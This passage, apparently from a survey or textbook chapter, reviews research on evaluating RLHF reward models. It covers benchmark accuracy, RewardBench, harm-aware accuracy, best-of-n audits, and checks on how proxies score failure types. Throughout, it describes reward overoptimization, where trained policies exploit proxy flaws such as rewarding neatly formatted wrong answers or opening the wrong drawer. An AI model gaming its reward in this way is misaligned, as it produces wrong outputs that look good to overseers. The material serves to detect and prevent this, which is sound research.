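The second row shows how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate proxy. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that proxy produced the best of the nine policies, 1/2 if it produced the second best, and so on. Choosing a proxy at random would give an average of 0.31, so accuracy helps, but the most accurate proxy often doesn't produce the best policy. Proxies with similar accuracy could also produce policies of quite different quality.

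The 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they contain much less information than 90 independent experiments would. These proxies differ only in the share of flipped labels, whereas public reward models also differ in their training data, size and biases. Accuracy may not capture all of those differences equally well.

Wen and colleagues also tried expected calibration error, but it barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation for best-of-n is unsurprising, because stretching a proxy's scores changes its calibration error but not which response scores highest.

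### Choosing the test responses

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality depends on which responses the test set compares. Wen and colleagues ranked responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive test sets paired a preferred response from near the top with a rejected one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which leads its policy to produce more responses like those near the top. This fits the theory that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most under strong optimization.

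Using the base policy's own responses in place of RewardBench's original ones did not consistently make the test more predictive. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the test responses seems to matter more than which model wrote them.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs on math problems, using 14 public reward models. Math lets a program check the answers, so they could use correctness as the true reward. They first measured how far each proxy departed from it under best-of-n. They fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to both the true and the proxy reward, which gave two curves, f and g, and computed

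γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence. A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. It predicted the results of both best-of-64 and PPO well, but it takes 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, or more than 500,000 scores per reward model. They therefore looked for a small test that predicts γ. The table gives r², the square of the ordinary correlation, for five of the designs with one of their two policies.

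| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One, in three styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

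The first design, which RewardBench uses for math, predicted almost nothing about the quality of the trained policy. Its correct solutions are written by humans, who skip steps, and average 219 tokens, while its wrong solutions are machine-written and average 407. A reward model can therefore pass the test by scoring shorter solutions higher, which doesn't help it choose between two long ones. Rewriting the human solutions removes that shortcut. Using several wrong solutions also helps if they contain different mistakes, but three versions of the same mistake in different styles add little.

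In the last design, a reward model passes only if it scores every correct solution above every wrong one. Kim and colleagues also tried a plain average over all nine pairs of correct and wrong solutions. The strict rule predicted best-of-n results better, while the average predicted PPO results better. The researchers suggest that PPO depends more on a steady signal than on a strictly correct ranking.

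They also found that the benchmark designs that matched γ most closely weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while another that tracked γ almost perfectly had only 0.74. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law and warn against designing benchmarks to match γ. The evidence for this is weak, because with 14 reward models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.91. Comparing two designs on the same reward models is more precise than that interval suggests, but the gap could still be due to chance.

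### Prompts, and the number of responses to each

Accuracy predicts policy quality better when the test prompts resemble the ones the policy will face, at least for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on code prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with policy quality on code, but only 0.24 with policy quality on math. This pattern didn't hold under PPO, where accuracy on math prompts predicted the policy's math performance worse (0.15) than accuracy on safety prompts did (0.31). PPO updates one set of weights on all the prompts, so errors in one category can affect the policy's behavior in another.

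Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Using a rank correlation instead of accuracy as the metric added about another 0.01 to 0.02. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts.

This advice depends on how much work labeling takes. Ranking five responses can take seven or more comparisons, while a pair takes one. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and added realistic label noise, extra responses still helped for best-of-n, though the gains shrank quickly, and they brought no clear benefit for PPO. Where a program can check answers, labeling takes almost no effort, so a developer can use dozens of responses per prompt.

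### Human votes on the trained policies

All of these experiments used a computed true reward. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead asked people to judge the trained policies. They compared nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored the same responses. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and one of random rank became the rejected response. They then trained the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which gave nine policies that differed only in the reward model used.

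The researchers then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The untrained Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below it, although the differences were within the margin of error.

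Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements would have predicted these scores. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and each prompt has 32 responses from one model. These prompts cover general knowledge, math, science, programming and following instructions.

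Accuracy on the human votes predicted policy quality best, with a correlation of 0.77, even though the most accurate of the nine reward models agreed with voters only 67% of the time. With 16,000 votes, the differences between reward models remain measurable despite the noise. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted less well overall, and math was the most informative single subject. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy quality.

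A score near the bottom of a reward model's range across categories, such as math, coding and hard prompts, also predicted policy quality better than the model's average score did, raising the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The improvement is small for a sample of only nine proxies, but it agrees with the theory that a few bad errors can outweigh good average performance.

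Some of the 0.77 correlation may reflect shared taste. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, so a reward model that favors the style the site's visitors like will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change. The two best policies also came from reward models called Athene, which four of the paper's authors had helped build.

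### RewardBench 2

RewardBench's poor results prompted a successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of them are unpublished questions from real users. Older benchmarks often reuse prompts from the tests that developers later run on the trained policy, so a high correlation between benchmark and test scores might come from the shared prompts.

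In five of the six areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark, which leaves more room to tell good ones apart. The sixth area, called Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the score gaps among correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones. Plain accuracy doesn't measure these gaps, but they matter in reinforcement learning because a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" will teach the policy to always say red.

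Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results. They describe the scores as a helpful signal for PPO, except that performance can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy have different lineages, meaning they derive from unrelated base models. They conclude that taking the top reward model on a leaderboard doesn't guarantee a good policy.

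### Harm-aware accuracy

In Shang and colleagues' theory, errors on responses that score below the policy's average are mostly harmless, so they tried to improve accuracy as a metric by ignoring those errors. Their harm-aware accuracy counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below the higher of the chosen response's score and the policy's average score.

In the example with four responses, proxies 2 and 3 both have an accuracy of 83%, but only proxy 2, which swaps the top two responses, has any regret. Proxy 3 swaps the bottom two, and its harm-aware accuracy is 100% because it gives the worst response a score of 0.2, which is below its average of 0.525. Proxy 2's harm-aware accuracy is still 83% because its mistake involves a score of 1.0.

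Harm-aware accuracy can also miss a serious mistake. If the proxy gives the best available response a very low score, training will move the policy away from it, but the metric doesn't count this as an error as long as the rejected responses are below average too. Identifying the chosen response as the best one available would require the true reward.

Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computation than PPO, and repeated each run three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy typically predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the proxy with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But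 every version of accuracy had correlations below 0.4 with the gain, and some were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Proxies | Optimizer | True reward | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different shares of flipped labels | Best-of-n, PPO | Another of the ten | 0.75, 0.61 |
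| Frick and colleagues | 9 with high benchmark scores | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 public models | PPO | Correct math answers | Above 0.91 for one design |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 with a wide range of benchmark scores | RLOO | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |

Chance explains part of the spread in the correlations. With nine proxies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, and with 13 proxies, a correlation of 0.4 has an interval of about −0.19 to 0.78. These intervals overlap widely, but Shang and colleagues found low correlations with all four of their language models, which chance is less likely to explain.

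The correlation between accuracy and policy quality also depends on how widely the proxies' accuracies vary. Suppose quality rises with accuracy, with some scatter unrelated to accuracy, and the correlation is 0.75. With proxies whose accuracies are half as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.49, and with a quarter of the spread it falls to 0.27, although the link between accuracy and quality is the same in all three cases. Frick and colleagues chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, which narrows the range of RewardBench scores. Their negative correlation shows that RewardBench can't separate the top models, but it doesn't show that a high score is no better than a low one. A narrow range can't explain the low correlations in Shang and colleagues' study, because they chose reward models with a wide range of scores.

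The choice of optimizer is a more likely reason. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. The DPO training in the Chatbot Arena experiment also used only the order, since each reward model served only to rank 16 responses. Policy-gradient methods also depend on the size of the score gaps and on how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses, which accuracy doesn't measure. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. Kim and colleagues' high correlation with PPO results shows that accuracy can still predict policy quality under policy-gradient training, at least on math, where correct and wrong answers differ clearly.

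The base policy also differs between studies, and Malik and colleagues' finding about lineage suggests that this matters. ArmoRM, which serves as the true reward, may score responses in ways that no person would. But Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with another gold model and with a GPT model judging the policies, so ArmoRM alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Each study tested only some of these factors, so their results don't show how much each one contributes to the disagreement.

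### Checking the top scores before choosing n

Most of these metrics average over all responses, while optimization favors the highest-scoring ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) raises the same objection to comparing average proxy reward with average gold reward, and proposes rescaling the two sets of scores and measuring the distance between their distributions. This distance takes the highest scores into account, but it is zero when two reward models give the same set of scores, even if they give them to different responses.

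Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, look directly at how good the top-scoring responses are. For each prompt they rank the responses by proxy score. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at position u in the ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

At n = 64, almost half of the weight falls on the top 1% of responses. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). If Q rises and then falls, V either does the same or falls throughout, so a developer can stop increasing n as soon as the true reward stops improving.

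The audit needs a pool of responses with known true rewards. The developer splits the prompts in half. On one half, they compute the average true reward of the top-scoring responses and subtract the average true reward of all responses. If the result is negative, they use the same half to choose a limit for n, then check on the other half whether the limit helps.

Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on the five kinds of checkable prompts in PPE, defining the top as the best four of 32 responses per prompt. The result was negative in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming. In one of these, best-of-n peaked at n = 2 and lost 6 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, any selection made the results worse, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32. Over the six combinations, limiting n raised the share of correct programs by 9 points. A gentler selection rule that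 doesn't need the audit achieved about the same improvement.

Ordinary accuracy would have caught most of these cases. Gui and colleagues compared the two methods by measuring how often each gave a higher risk to a case where a limit helped than to one where it didn't. The audit did so 98.3% of the time and accuracy 97.2%, which isn't a significant difference. Frick and colleagues' results show why accuracy did so well. On programming, two of the reward models that failed ranked a correct program above a wrong one only 44% and 49% of the time. Accuracy on programming alone was a clear warning, which an average over all tasks would have hidden. The audit's advantage is that the developer can also use it to find which values of n are safe.

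That information only covers values of n up to the size of the pool. In the one-in-a-thousand example, an audit with 32 responses per prompt would reveal no problem, although true reward begins to fall at about n = 32. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the problem would be obvious. Gui and colleagues prove that an error confined to a share δ of the ranking has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, and that no pool can rule out a fall in true reward at values of n larger than the pool.

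How a developer presents responses to the reward model can also change the result. In one test, a reward model called Tulu scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, once with the question and once without it. With the question, true reward did not fall significantly under best-of-n. Without it, true reward peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. Removing the question also changed the message format, and further tests suggested that the format was an important part of the cause. An audit should therefore use exactly the format that the developer will use in training.

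### Checking how the proxy scores each kind of failure

Luo and colleagues turned their drawer experiment into a general check for robot reward models. The developer runs the untrained policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the developer predicts that training will make them more common. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt, and their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts.

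The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right prediction in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It also worked better than measuring how accurately the reward model ranks successes above the failure in question. In one group of drawer experiments, the difference in average score had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for ranking accuracy.

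The damage also appeared on a real robot arm. The untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials. This rose to 24% after training in simulation against Robometer, and to 10% after training on the simulator's record of success. Success rates also rose, from 11% to 18% and 20% respectively, so they would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

Training more gently only slowed the growth of these failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. The new reward passed the check, and training on it raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2, about the same as training on the simulator's own record.

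Someone has to name the relevant kinds of failure before running the check. The evidence for it comes from two robot tasks, but the reasoning also applies to language models because the condition is the same one Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy.

### Ranking policies without training them

One way to evaluate a reward model without training a policy is to check whether it correctly ranks existing language models whose quality is known. Frick and colleagues tested this with 20 language models. The reward models ranked them well, and the best one's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking. But how well a reward model did on this test had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained on it. A reward model can rank language models correctly by recognizing the general style of the stronger ones, which doesn't help it choose between 16 answers from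 the same model.

The alternative is to estimate what the trained policy would do. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so a developer can draw responses from the base policy, find their true rewards R and compute

estimated true reward = Σ e^(rᵢ/β) · Rᵢ / Σ e^(rᵢ/β),

where rᵢ is the proxy score of response i. One pool of responses then serves for every proxy and every β. When β is small, a handful of responses carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

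Luo and colleagues tested such predictions in 26 settings where the policy could only choose among fixed options. The predicted and actual changes in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.89. When they trained the whole policy, the method still correctly predicted the direction of every significant change. They describe it as only a first approximation, however, because full training also creates behavior that the original policy never showed.

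### Two reward models compared

An invented example shows how these measurements fit together. A developer has a model that answers physics questions and wants to choose between reward models P and Q. The base policy's answers are of three kinds:

| Answer | Share | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 2 | 0, 1, 2 or 3, in 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% of cases |
| Plainly wrong | 45% | 0 | 0, 1, 2 or 3, in 40%, 36%, 20% and 4% of cases |
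| Wrong but neatly laid out | 5% | 3 | As for plainly wrong answers |

P is consistent but overrates neatly presented answers. Q makes many mistakes, but they don't depend on presentation. Human labelers also favor neat answers. They prefer a correct answer to a plainly wrong one 85% of the time, but to a neat wrong one only 30% of the time. All the accuracies below use pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, with ties counting as half.

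| Measurement | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against human labels | 84% | 66% |
| Accuracy against checked answers | 90% | 77% |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer is neat | 0% | 77% |
| Average score of neat wrong answers, minus the overall average | +1.85 | −0.51 |
| Correct answers with best-of-4 | 77% | 75% |
| Correct answers with best-of-16 | 44% | 87% |
| Estimated correct answers under a KL penalty, β = 1 | 72% | 72% |
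| Estimated correct answers under a KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 6% | 88% |

P leads by 18 points on the human labels. It even scores higher than a perfect proxy, which would match only 80% of these labels, because P shares the labelers' bias toward neat wrong answers. Checking the answers removes this bias from the test, but P still leads by 13 points because neat wrong answers are too rare to affect the average much.

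Splitting the wrong answers by kind reveals the problem, and a small sample is enough to distinguish 0% from 77%. The gap in average scores then shows that training on P will make neat wrong answers more common, while training on Q will make them rarer.

To learn how much optimization is safe, the developer needs more than these two measurements. They need a pool of checked answers, say 32 for each question. In this pool, P is slightly better for best-of-4 and much worse for best-of-16, so a developer who only draws four answers could reasonably choose P. The full curve is more useful than a single number for the top of the ranking. The top eighth of P's ranking is 60% correct, compared with 50% for the base policy, so P would pass an audit of that eighth even though best-of-32 is right only 19% of the time.

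For reinforcement learning, the reweighted pool favors Q, by a wide margin if the penalty is weak. But this estimate covers only the kinds of answers in the pool. Suppose the base policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million answers, and Q gives it a score of 10. A pool of 32,000 answers would almost certainly not contain it, but with β = 0.2 the optimal policy would write almost nothing else, because the extra score far exceeds the penalty. Training might never come across such an answer, or it might reach it through a series of small steps. The developer can only find out by training the policy and reading what it writes.

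Judging the trained policy is also the only option when the policy and reward model come from different lineages, when training runs for so long that the policy no longer resembles the base policy, or when the developer can't check the answers in the pool. It takes about 400 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 55% from 50%, and twice that to do so reliably. The judges need a better way to recognize a good answer than the original labelers had. With β = 0.2, P's policy gives neat wrong answers 94% of the time and Q's policy is right 88% of the time, but the people who labeled the test set would prefer P's policy in most comparisons.
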